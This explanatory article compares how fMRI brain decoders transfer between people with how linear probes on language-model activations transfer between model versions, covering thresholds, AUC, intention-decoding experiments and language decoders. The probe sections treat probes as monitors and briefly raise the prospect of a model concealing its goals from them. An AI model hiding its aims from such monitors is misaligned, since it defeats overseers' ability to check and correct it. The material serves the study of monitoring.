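# Transfer of brain decoders between people and of AI probes between model versions

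## What brain decoders and AI probes are, and what it means for one to transfer

A brain decoder is a statistical model that predicts what a person perceives, thinks or intends from a recording of their brain activity. An AI probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Neuroscientists use decoders to study how the brain carries information and, increasingly, to help people who cannot speak or move. AI safety researchers use probes because a network's internal numbers can reveal things its output does not, such as that an answer is deceptive.

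To build a brain decoder or an AI probe, researchers record activity in one brain or network under known conditions and fit a model to the recordings. Transfer means using that model on another person, or another version of the AI system, whose recordings were not used to fit it.

### From a brain scan to a prediction

Much decoding research relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen known as the BOLD response (Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues, 2012, *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*). The measurement is also slow and coarse. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres across that each hold many thousands of neurons, and records one number per voxel per image. Each image took 2.73 seconds in an experiment by Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), *Reading Hidden Intentions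 in the Human Brain*.

A voxel pattern is the list of these numbers for a chosen set of voxels. With N voxels, the list marks a point in a space of N dimensions, and the decoder identifies which region of that space belongs to which mental state. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain this with a hypothetical experiment in which people look at striped patches tilted left or right. To simplify the example to two voxels, suppose a left tilt produces the responses (3, 1) and a right tilt produces (1, 3). The average is 2 in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at overall activity finds no difference, but the patterns distinguish the two tilts perfectly.

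A linear classifier exploits such differences by weighted addition. It multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

A positive score means one answer and a negative score the other. With weights of 1 and −1 and an offset of zero, the left tilt scores 2 and the right tilt −2. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

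A fitting procedure finds the weights from training data, which are patterns labeled with the right answer. Researchers then test the classifier on data they held back, because with many voxels and few trials, almost any procedure can find weights that fit chance patterns in its training set. Haynes and his co-workers had eight people silently choose between adding and subtracting two numbers. For each person, they trained a classifier on seven of eight scanning runs and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every run had served as the test. The best region of prefrontal cortex gave 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels came from the answers participants picked at the end of each trial, which showed whether they had been planning to add or subtract.

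High accuracy doesn't show what information a classifier uses. Ritchie and his co-authors point out that researchers can decode the tilt of stripes from primary visual cortex, although a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode tilt there. Proposed explanations include each voxel happening to sample slightly more cells of one preference than another, large-scale biases in how the region maps the visual field, and activity at the edges of the stimulus. Ritchie and his co-authors draw a lesson about what the brain represents, but the dispute also matters for transfer. Sampling accidents would differ between people, so a decoder that relies on them should fail on a new person. Biases in the visual map are more likely to recur across people.

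### From activations to a prediction

Current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to this list, and engineers call the running sum the residual stream. Its values at one layer for one input are the activations there, and they serve the same role as the voxel pattern in fMRI. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models in which the list has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

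Brain decoders and AI probes differ in the quality of the measurements they rely on. Researchers with access to a network can copy out every activation directly, as often as they like, rather than inferring activity from blood flow. They can also run exactly the same inputs through two models, quickly making comparisons that would take hours of scanning in people.

A linear probe computes the same weighted sum as the decoder above, usually written w · x + b, with activations in place of voxels. Tsatsos trained his probe on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written so that alarming words appear in both groups. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is unsafe. He averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, rescaled every coordinate to a common spread, and fitted the weights by logistic regression,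 which also turns the score into a probability.

Ritchie's worry applies here too. A classifier given only the characters of the prompts did clearly worse than the probes on XSTest. On a second set of prompts, written by other authors, the probes' lead was smaller, and in one model it fell to 0.03 on the accuracy scale explained below. The probes were partly detecting text that looks harmful, whether or not it is. Such a probe can transfer to a new model with no loss of accuracy and still be poor at detecting what it is named for.

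### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Using a probe's score as an alarm requires a threshold, and the probe flags any case that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

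If three harmful prompts score 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2, and four harmless ones score 1.1, −0.4, −0.8 and −1.5, there are twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The first harmful prompt scores higher than all four harmless ones, and each of the other two scores higher than three, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. A threshold of zero catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags one of the four harmless ones.

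Suppose an update to the model raises every score by 1. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.83, but the old threshold now flags three of the four harmless prompts. Something similar happened when Tsatsos moved his probes from four base models to versions with further training. AUC on the second prompt set changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but at the unchanged threshold, the share of alarming but benign prompts that the probes flagged went from 29–42% to 38–68%. A probe that is said to "transfer" may therefore still rank prompts about as well as before but raise more false alarms at its old threshold.

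Some studies report separation as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of their spread. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with equal spread, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90.

### What counts as another individual

Neuroscientists call decoding within-subject when the training and test data come from the same person, and between-subject when they come from different people. The experiment on addition and subtraction was within-subject, with separate classifiers for each of the eight participants.

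For AI models, the boundary between individuals is less obvious, because one model can be made from another. A developer first trains a base model on a large body of text, starting from random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A successor is made by training the same base further, for example through instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, or distillation, which trains the model on text that a stronger model wrote. A separately trained model starts from different random weights and often has a different architecture. A new generation of a commercial system may be either a successor or a separately trained model, and its name does not show which.

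This difference determines whether there is any reason to expect the old weights to fit. A successor is trained further from the base model, so the 500th entry in its activation list may still play much the same role as it did in the base model. In two separately trained models, there is no reason for entry 500 in one to correspond to entry 500 in the other, and the lists may not even be the same length. Two people are more like separately trained models, although their common anatomy gives them a rough correspondence that the models lack. The closest equivalent to a successor in neuroscience is the same person scanned again some months later.

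A frozen probe keeps its old weights, offset and rescaling after the model is updated. A refitted probe is trained again on the updated model. Comparing the two on the updated model shows how much performance is lost by reusing the old probe, even when its score has risen. Tsatsos's probe had an AUC of 0.899 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The frozen copy scored 0.926 on the instruction-tuned successor, but a refitted probe scored 0.951. The successor was easier to probe, and the frozen probe captured only part of that improvement.

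### Three answers

In the two-voxel example, a second person's voxels might have swapped roles, so that a left tilt gives (1, 3). The first person's decoder would then be wrong every time on the second person's data. A researcher could either collect labelled trials from the second person and fit new weights, or show both people the same pictures, discover the swap, and undo it before applying the old decoder. The old decoder would work unchanged only if the voxels had the same roles in both people.

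The first answer is to train a new decoder for each person, or to refit the probe for each model release. This has long been normal practice with brains. Csaky, van Es and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Brain Decoding Across Subjects with Deep Learning*, call decoding typically subject-specific. Doctrow's summary for the US National Institutes of Health, *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, describes a language decoder that could work only for the person whose data it was trained on. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) supports the practice on grounds of efficiency, reporting that more hours from each participant improve decoding more than additional participants do. The paper limits this finding to data like its own, which came from eight people with 13.5 hours each.

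Others would use a map to carry over the old decoder or probe. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, train decoders on reference participants, then fit linear models that predict each reference voxel's response from the new participant's voxels, using stories or silent films that all the participants have heard or seen. This worked better than a decoder trained only on the same amount of the new participant's data, but worse than one trained on ten hours of that participant's data. Hyperalignment is a similar method that rotates each person's voxel space into a common one. For neural networks, the equivalent is a realignment map, a linear translation from one model's activations into the other's coordinates, which a researcher fits by running the same inputs through both models.

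The third answer, advocated mainly by people working on AI, is to reuse the old decoder or probe unchanged. Tsatsos defends this for successor models, assuming that further training preserves a representation closely enough that the old boundary still separates the classes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses this approach. It fits a probe for whether a model treats a statement as true, using 1,600 statements and the unmodified model, and then scores fine-tuned versions with the frozen probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives more qualified support. Its probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and final checkpoints with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′, enough to lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.88, when they read activations at the text itself. They transferred only partly at the later position where the model's answer forms.

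### The price of rebuilding

Each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months, so an auditor who must rebuild a probe for each new model has to do it often. For a probe of harmful requests, this is little more than a nuisance, because the labels describe the prompts and stay valid when the model changes. Tsatsos lists collecting labelled prompts as part of the work of retraining, but he could fit a new probe to every successor with the XSTest prompts he already had.

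A goal probe, which is meant to read what a model is pursuing, is harder to retrain after an update. Its labels describe the model, and the new version may pursue a different aim on the same prompt, so the old labels can become false. Developers then have to determine what the new model was pursuing in each training example, which is hard when the model may have reason to conceal it. Reusing the old probe would avoid this work, as would a realignment map, which requires running the same inputs through both models but needs no labels.

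## Why decoders of intentions are trained on one person at a time

Decoding a person's intentions raises the same labelling problem as reading an AI system's goals. Researchers can't tell from what is on the screen what a participant has privately decided, so the labels have to come from the participant. In all the main fMRI experiments on intentions, researchers took the labels from what participants did a few seconds later and trained a separate classifier for each person.

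### A private choice between adding and subtracting

In an experiment by Haynes and colleagues, the word "select" cued participants to choose silently whether to add or subtract. They held this choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before two two-digit numbers appeared. Two seconds later, they saw four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong numbers. If the numbers were 34 and 21, a participant who picked 55 had been adding and one who picked 13 had been subtracting. Participants chose a wrong number only about 5% of the time. Using these answers to label each trial assumes that nobody switched tasks after the numbers appeared.

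The four answers appeared in random positions, so participants couldn't plan a finger movement during the delay. Otherwise, a classifier could have succeeded by decoding the planned movement, which is much easier to detect than an abstract intention.

The researchers used a "searchlight" to find where the brain held the intention. They drew a sphere with a radius of three voxels around each voxel in prefrontal cortex and trained a linear classifier on the roughly 120 voxels inside. Each scanning run provided one pattern for addition and one for subtraction, each estimated from all the run's trials of that kind, which gave sixteen patterns per person. The 71% accuracy is the share of these patterns that the classifiers labelled correctly. Accuracy for a single decision would probably be lower, since one trial is noisier than an average of many.

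The 71% accuracy came from the front part of medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain. Four regions on the outer side of the frontal lobes gave lower accuracy, but still above chance. Once participants started calculating, accuracy in all five regions fell to chance, and the intention could instead be decoded from a region higher and further back on the inner surface. Overall activity in the front medial region was the same for both intentions, so the information lay entirely in the pattern across voxels.

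The researchers aligned the eight participants' scans to a standard set of coordinates, mapped classifier accuracy for each person, and averaged the maps. A high average at one location means that classifiers trained there did well, but the participants didn't necessarily share a pattern of activity, because each classifier had its own weights. The average would be just as high if voxels that were more active for one intention in one person were less active for it in another.

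### Free choices, predicted in advance

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), participants chose both when to act and what to do. They watched letters that changed every half second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. The button they pressed served as the label for the decoder. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. In almost nine out of ten cases, this put the decision within a second of the button press.

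The researchers scanned only people who, without being asked to, had used both buttons about equally in an earlier test, and they analysed data from twelve of them. They trained separate classifiers for each person at thirteen points in time around the decision, again holding out one of the ten runs at a time. Activity in two regions predicted the choice before participants were aware of making it. These were frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and a parietal area on the inner surface towards the back. Accuracy was about 60%, and the predictive signal was present seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, Soon and his co-authors estimated that the neural activity itself came up to ten seconds before the decision.

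A later experiment combined the two designs. It was first published in 2013 and included in Soon's 2017 dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*. Seventeen people decided at a moment of their own choosing whether to add or subtract, then did so with the next two numbers on the screen. Their answers again showed which task they had chosen. Up to four seconds before the reported decision, the classifiers' accuracy was 59.5% in medial frontopolar cortex and 59.0% in the parietal area. After the decision, it reached 64.2% in the angular gyrus, a region involved in recalling arithmetic facts. The classifiers couldn't predict from any of these regions which hand the participant would answer with, so they weren't simply detecting a planned movement.

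### How much an accuracy of 60% means

The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of such fMRI predictions at 55–60% and calls it small but significant. In the 2008 experiment, each participant supplied twenty patterns, two per run. Random guessing would label at least twelve of the twenty correctly about a quarter of the time, so a score of 60% from one participant is weak evidence. At a single location, guessing would produce an average of at least 60% across twelve participants roughly one time in a thousand. Soon and colleagues also corrected for having searched many locations and time points.

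The result is good evidence that the information exists, but it is far from a method for reading one person's next choice. Participants made only about ten choices per run, so each pattern averaged about five of them. The reported accuracies also come from the brain locations where decoding worked best, which tends to inflate them slightly.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, raised a more serious objection. They repeated both kinds of task without a scanner and trained a linear classifier only on people's earlier responses. It predicted the next choice about as well as the published classifiers had from frontopolar activity. People are bad at choosing at random, so a brain pattern left over from the previous choice could appear to predict the next one.

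In their reply, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that the previous choice predicted the next with 62–64% accuracy in their own data. But they argue that a leftover signal would have to be implausibly clear to explain the brain results. To see why, take choices one at a time and suppose that the brain pattern reveals the previous choice with accuracy a. If the previous choice predicts the next one with accuracy 0.63, the pattern's accuracy for the next choice is

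0.63a + 0.37(1 − a)

For this to reach 0.60, *a* must be about 0.88. A signal that strong should be easy to find, so the researchers relabelled each pattern with the previous choice and ran the analysis again. The results were indistinguishable from chance. When they pooled the brain regions to gain statistical power, accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming choice than for the previous one. This answers the objection well for the 2008 and 2013 experiments, but the reanalysis didn't include the 2007 experiment on addition and subtraction.

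Other attempts to find early signals have had less success. Jeay Bizot (2023) reported in a conference abstract that classifiers could not predict spontaneous choices of what to do until very close to the movement, although electrical signs of preparation began at least a second earlier. Electrical recordings and fMRI pick up different signals, so this doesn't directly contradict the fMRI results. *Proactive Recruitment of Frontoparietal and Salience Networks for Voluntary Decisions* used fMRI with a richer task and found no significant information about which colour participants would choose, either at the start or at the midpoint of a trial. It is also unclear what kind of decision these experiments capture because, as *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum* points out, participants generally chose between moving the left or right hand, with no consequences and no reason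 to prefer either.

The size of the effect matters for transfer even if all these objections are wrong. A classifier with 60% accuracy is only ten points better than guessing, so even a modest mismatch between two brains could make it useless.

### Why one person's weights may not fit another person

Researchers usually compare brains by anatomical alignment, in which software shifts and stretches each scan to match a template so that the same coordinates mark roughly the same place in everyone. The match is only rough because the cortex is a folded sheet and people's folds differ. Two points a few millimetres apart in the template may be neighbours on the same fold in one person but lie on opposite sides of a groove in another.

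Researchers often blur the images to make up for this, which makes brains easier to compare. Haynes and colleagues blurred theirs with a 6 mm filter when looking for regions where overall activity rose, but not for decoding, because blurring would have removed some of the detail the classifiers needed. Averaging the two voxels in the striped-patch example loses information in the same way.

Voxel size is another obstacle. A voxel 3 mm on each side covers 27 cubic millimetres of tissue, and the scanner's grid falls at a slightly different position on every brain. Haynes, Soon and their co-authors suggest that cells with the same preference may form small clusters in prefrontal cortex. If so, a voxel's preference for one intention could depend on which clusters happen to fall inside it, as has been proposed for stripes in visual cortex, and could differ from person to person. It is not settled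 whether these clusters exist, and the researchers also consider a code spread across a larger population of cells.

The patterns that predicted a decision still differed between people when scanned at higher resolution. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the left-or-right experiment with voxels 1 mm on each side, covering only the front of the brain. They analysed eleven people and reached 57% accuracy in frontopolar cortex just before the decision. When they mapped which button each voxel in the best region was associated with, each participant had a different pattern. The best region for the group was also not the best for each individual, and it was in the left hemisphere, whereas the corresponding region in the 2008 study was in the right.

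These maps fit the idea that each brain has its own fine-scale layout, but they don't prove it. With accuracy so close to chance, the maps must contain a lot of noise, and two noisy maps of the same layout would also look different. If maps made from two halves of one person's data agreed much better than maps from two different people, the differences between people would be real.

Soon raises the possibility that neurons in frontopolar cortex take on different roles depending on the task. This would make transfer even harder, because which cells represent "left" might depend on a person's history, and two brains with identical folds could have opposite patterns. The same flexibility could make a decoder stop working over time, even in the person it was trained on. Soon and Bode trained and tested their classifiers within a single scanning session, so their results don't show how long a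 decoder would keep working.

Research on vision gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost with anatomical alignment. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) trained classifiers to identify which of seven kinds of face or object a person was looking at (*A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*). The classifiers were right 63% of the time when trained on the person's own data and 45% of the time when trained on other people's anatomically aligned data, compared with 14% for guessing. The paper introduced hyperalignment to recover the lost accuracy.

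Anatomical alignment thus preserved about three-fifths of the accuracy above chance. If an intention decoder kept the same proportion, its accuracy would fall from 60% to about 56%, and it would take many more participants to show that this was above chance. The real loss could be larger or smaller, since intentions are decoded from a different part of the brain. Training on more people wouldn't necessarily help. If a voxel responds more before a left press in half of the participants and more before a right press in the other half, a classifier trained on all of them will give it a weight near zero.

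### Signals that do carry over

Some brain decoders work on new people without refitting. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, trained a decoder on responses to heat applied to the skin. In a new group of people, it correctly identified 93% of the cases of painful heat and 93% of the cases of harmless warmth. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States Across Individuals*, trained classifiers to identify which of eight tasks a person was doing. The classifiers were right 80% of the time for people left out of the training data, compared with 13% for guessing.

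The obvious explanation is that these decoders can use coarse differences in brain activity. Gambling and reading, for example, engage different regions to different degrees, so a misalignment of a few millimetres matters little. The experiments on intentions also found a few coarse differences. In the 2008 study, the motor cortex on each side was more active when people pressed with the opposite hand. Each side of the brain controls the opposite hand in almost everyone, so a decoder that compared the two sides would probably work on a new person. But this difference appeared only after the decision. In frontopolar cortex, where the early information was found, overall activity was virtually identical for both choices.

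The 2013 experiment shows a similar contrast. The angular gyrus became more active when participants did arithmetic, and a decoder shared between people could plausibly detect that increase. But the region was equally active for addition and subtraction, so distinguishing them required the fine pattern of activity. Choosing also produces a coarse signal. *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments, found that choosing freely, rather than following an instruction, consistently raises activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and in the anterior insula. A researcher could use that increase to tell that someone is choosing, but not which option they prefer.

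Coarse differences can't be the whole explanation, because some patterns within a single region also carry over between people. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, studied how the brain represents the pleasantness of pictures and tastes. Using data from other people, they could classify how pleasant an experience was for one person from patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. This did not work with patterns for pleasantness in visual areas or in a region that handles taste.

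The evidence that emotion decoders transfer between people is weaker. In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, researchers applied existing emotion classifiers to 21 new people, who let their minds wander in the scanner and occasionally reported how they felt. Across the group, the classifiers' scores tended to be higher for the emotion a person reported than for the others (p = 0.02, uncorrected), but decoding one person's mood would require a much stronger effect.

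Pain and pleasure probably depend on brain systems that develop in much the same way in everyone. Addition and subtraction are learned skills that make similar demands on the same regions, so there is less reason to expect the pattern that separates them to match between people. This explanation is plausible, but the studies of intentions don't test it. None of the four describes training a classifier on some participants and testing it on the others. The closest result is from Poldrack and his co-authors, whose classifiers identified the task a person was already performing rather than one they privately intended to perform.

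Testing whether these decoders transfer between people would take little new work. Researchers in the 2007 and 2008 experiments had already moved the scans into standard coordinates before training their classifiers, so they could hold back one participant at a time for testing instead of one run. Accuracy above chance would show that people share part of the code for intentions. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either poor alignment between brains or differences in the code could cause it.

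For now, the practical case for training a decoder on each person is strong. Haynes and colleagues scanned each participant for eight runs of about seven minutes, and Soon and colleagues used ten runs of five minutes, so each person supplied all the brain patterns and labels their classifier needed in under an hour. With accuracy this low, using another person's decoder to save that hour would risk losing most of the signal. Another person's decoder would be more useful for someone who couldn't or wouldn't perform the task or report their choices.

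## Language decoders and the subject's cooperation

Researchers who decode language don't have to ask participants for labels, because they know which words they played. But they do need hours of recordings from someone willing to lie in a scanner and listen. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) built a decoder that turns fMRI recordings into running text, and tested whether it would work on people who didn't cooperate. They concluded that the decoder needs a person's cooperation both to train it and to use it. They tested these two claims in separate experiments, and news reports overstated both.

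### Predicting the brain from the words

Three people each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. According to Doctrow, the brain recordings came from members of the lab, who were presumably more patient than most volunteers.

The scanner took an image every two seconds, and a storyteller says four to six words in that time. The change in blood flow after each word lasts several seconds, so every image mixes the responses to many words, and the words can't be decoded one at a time. The researchers instead trained a model to predict brain activity from words, then used it to check guesses about what the person had heard.

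This encoding model starts from the text. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, rebuilt the decoder and describe its parts. GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, processes each word of a story together with five words of context, and the activations in its ninth layer serve as a numerical description of the word's meaning. For each voxel, the researchers fit weights that convert these descriptions into a predicted response:

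r̂ᵥ(t) = Σ_d w_{v,d} · f(t − d)

Here r̂ᵥ(t) is the predicted response of voxel v at time t, f(t − d) is the description of the words heard d seconds earlier, and the sum runs over several delays because blood flow responds slowly. Ridge regression fits the model, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't fit noise. A scan has on the order of 100,000 voxels, and the decoder uses the 10,000 whose responses the encoding model predicts best.

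To go from a scan back to words, the decoder applies Bayes' rule:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

A language model supplies the last term, the probability that anyone would say these words in this order. The encoding model supplies the middle term, which is high when the response it predicts for a word sequence is close to the recorded response. A noise model of the encoding model's usual errors determines how much each mismatch counts, so a mismatch in an unreliable voxel lowers the term only slightly.

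There are too many possible word sequences to score them all, so the decoder builds its text step by step with a beam search, which keeps a limited number of candidate sequences. A separate linear model first uses activity in the auditory cortex to estimate when each word occurred. At each estimated time, the language model proposes likely next words for every candidate. The encoding model then predicts the brain's response to each extended sequence, and the search keeps the sequences whose predicted responses best match the scan.

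Suppose one candidate ends in "I don't have my" and the language model proposes "wallet", "keys" and "license". The encoding model predicts the response of 10,000 voxels to each of the three versions. If the recording best matches the prediction for "license", that version moves up the ranking, but the version with "keys" may stay in the search and overtake it after later images.

Only the language model is the same for everyone. The choice of voxels, their weights, the noise model and the estimate of word timing all come from one person's recordings, so these parts would have to fit a second person's brain.

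### What the decoder produced

Tang and colleagues tested the decoders on a ten-minute story that was not in the training data. Its narrator jumps out of her boyfriend's car at night and shares a pack of cigarettes with a stranger. The table compares fragments of the story with the decoders' output at two moments.

| Time | Story | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
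| 300 s | "i don't have my driver's license yet" | "i had to get my license to drive" | "call a friend and ask him to drive" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
| 190 s | "she strikes again yes fire puff inhale" | "they are immediately shot and blown to pieces" | "a loud pop and a puff of smoke" | "he took the needle and filled it with blood" |

The passage Doctrow quotes, from participant 3's decoder at 300 seconds, is among the best. The other two decoders also mentioned driving at that moment, so the match isn't a chance result from one participant. But when the women light their cigarettes, only participant 2's decoder produced anything similar. Long stretches of all three transcripts have no recognisable connection to the story.

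Researchers score such output with measures borrowed from machine translation. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of decoded words that also occur in the real text. METEOR also gives credit for related words, and BERTScore compares words by their language-model representations, so a paraphrase can score well. Suvakovic and colleagues report the original results for the test story as 0.23–0.25 on BLEU-1, 0.16–0.17 on METEOR and about 0.81 on BERTScore.

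These figures are hard to interpret alone, because any two pieces of English share words such as "and" and "I". In *MapGuide*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) reran the decoder on three people's recordings and compared its text with the story in 20-second windows. They did the same for 200 random word sequences to establish a chance level. Averaged over four measures, the decoder scored 7.4, 7.3 and 11.6 standard deviations above chance for the three participants. Between 83% and 88% of the windows passed the study's threshold for improvement over random text.

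Scores this far above chance leave little doubt that the output depends on what the person heard, but they are weaker evidence of the output's quality. Averages over a whole story vary little from one random sequence to the next, so a small but steady advantage amounts to many standard deviations. The test also used only one story. Suvakovic and colleagues tried their version of the decoder on three other stories, using data from one of the original participants, and it averaged 0.18 on BLEU-1 and 0.13 on METEOR. The comparison is rough because the stories and the split between training and test data were different, but the published scores may somewhat overstate how well the decoder works.

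Fluent text isn't evidence of decoding either, because the fluency comes from the language model. Suvakovic and colleagues showed this with a second decoder, which fed brain recordings directly into a newer language model, Llama 3.2. This decoder picked the correct next word out of 100 options 43% of the time. It still scored about 43% when the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, so the language model had been predicting from the preceding words alone.

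The participants also imagined telling five one-minute stories. The decoders were still trained only on heard speech, but the researchers could identify each story from the decoded text, where guessing would be right one time in five. Some segments were significantly more similar to the story than chance would predict, though the text matched less closely than it did for heard speech. In one story, the narrator drives around Manhattan looking for a parking space. Participant 3's decoded text had a narrator who searched for a place and "came up empty", while participant 2's described turning left and right through a building. For a story about visiting a Himalayan temple, participant 1's decoded text described a plane journey with a friend who had cancer.

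The decoders described silent films in general terms at best. While participant 3 watched an animation in which storks deliver babies, the decoder produced text about a woman with a toddler. It can work without speech because the brain regions it uses respond to meaning in both words and pictures. But when a boy in another film folded his arms to copy his father and grandfather, participant 1's decoder produced text about a brother who got drunk and killed himself, which would badly mislead anyone who took it for a record of the participant's thoughts.

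In all of these tasks, the researchers chose what the participant would hear, imagine or watch, and they needed to know this to score the decoder's output. The results therefore don't show how well the decoder would read unprompted thoughts.

### Decoders trained on other people

In the first cooperation test, Tang and colleagues trained decoders on recordings from other people, then used anatomy to match the brains and applied the decoders to a participant whose data they had left out. The conference abstract *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2022) reports that these decoders performed "substantially worse" than decoders trained on the participant's own data. The researchers take this as a sign that nobody can train a working decoder for a person who refuses to take part.

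The result also helps rule out the problem that Suvakovic and colleagues found in their second decoder. The language model was the same whether the recordings came from the participant or from others, so if the results had depended only on the language model, changing the recordings would have made no difference.

The test is weaker evidence about privacy. News reports, including Doctrow's, described a large drop in performance as an impossibility. Medical Xpress' *Decoder uses fMRI brain scans to reconstruct human thoughts* (2022) relays the researchers' claim that nobody could use the technology on a person without their knowledge or consent, because it must first be trained on that person's data. The experiment shows only that this decoder worked poorly across people when the researchers aligned the subjects' brains by anatomy.

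Haxby and colleagues had already lost a good part of their accuracy on faces and objects when they aligned brains anatomically, which gave good reason to expect the method to do badly here. A language decoder that relies on the detailed responses of 10,000 voxels could lose at least as much accuracy. Tang and Huth later used a functional map to transfer decoders between people, so the first test measured the limits of one alignment method.

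Even with functional alignment, a researcher needs some recordings from the new person. That still requires some cooperation, but much less than 16 hours of attentive listening. The person has to lie still in a scanner, but doesn't have to know that the recordings will be used for decoding. For example, someone might agree to a scan only for a medical study.

Cooperation in training is also hard to withdraw. Other laboratories now use a dataset that includes recordings from three heavily scanned participants. Zhao and colleagues trained new decoders for these people without scanning them again. Their method uses a nonlinear network to predict the language model's description of the text directly from the brain data. It extracted more from the same recordings, raising the average score from 7.4 to 12.6 standard deviations above random text for participant 1, and from 11.6 to 13.0 for participant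 3. A laboratory would still need new scans to decode anything new from these people, but it could train any later decoder on the existing recordings.

Tang and colleagues were more careful than the news coverage. They warn that future developments could allow decoders to get around both requirements, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. They also suggest improving accuracy by combining the meaning of words with lower-level features such as their sounds, or by showing people the decoder's output in real time so that they can adapt to it. Feedback would require more cooperation from the participant, but better features would not, and they could make a decoder useful with poorer data or a poorer match between brains.

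### More hours or more people

If recordings from other people could replace a person's own, a large collection of scans would weaken the protection that training provides. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* tested a related question on the same collection of recordings. The paper describes its data as 13.5 hours from each of eight people, but only three had that much for training, and the other five had about four hours each.

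Its decoder ranks existing passages rather than writing text. A neural network converts a few seconds of brain activity into a numerical description of the words, and a computer then orders about 2,000 passages by how closely they match it. The score is how often the correct passage ranks in the top ten. Guessing would achieve this 0.5% of the time (10 in 2,000), although the paper prints the figure as 0.05%.

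The three participants with 13.5 hours of training data averaged 27% accuracy, and the best reached 36%. The five with about four hours averaged 6%. The two groups were different people, so individual differences could explain part of the gap, but accuracy also rose when the researchers gave the decoder more of one person's data, and it was still rising at 13.5 hours.

Tang and colleagues had reported diminishing returns from extra scanning sessions. Their larger training sets contained the smaller ones, so they checked whether this overlap explained the pattern. They simulated brain responses to 36 sessions of stories, trained decoders on non-overlapping sets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 sessions, and again found diminishing returns. The two results are compatible, because accuracy can keep rising while each additional hour adds less than the one before. The decoders and scores also differed too much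 to compare the curves directly.

The 2025 study also tested whether adding people helps, by training shared decoders on all 255 possible combinations of the eight participants. Each person had a separate first layer, which converted their voxels into a common format, and everyone shared the rest of the network. This time, the three people with extra recordings contributed only about as much as the others, so the full group supplied roughly 30 hours. For each participant, the study reported the best result from any combination that included them, which favours the shared decoders. Even so, adding people barely helped with a small network, and with a large one it reduced accuracy for some participants.

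This is good evidence that, at this scale, an extra hour of data from the person being decoded helps more than an hour from someone else. It doesn't test transfer to a new person, because every decoder's training data included the person it was tested on. The separate first layers also had to learn each person's voxels from scratch, without an explicit alignment step. The paper acknowledges that better alignment, or data from hundreds of people, might change the result.

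The researchers also varied how many stories the participants had in common, from none to all, while keeping the amount of data fixed at about 4.5 hours for each of three people. The overlap made almost no difference. Studies can therefore use different stories for each participant, which gives the decoder more variety. Shared stories may still be useful for alignment, because this network did not compare two people's responses to the same words.

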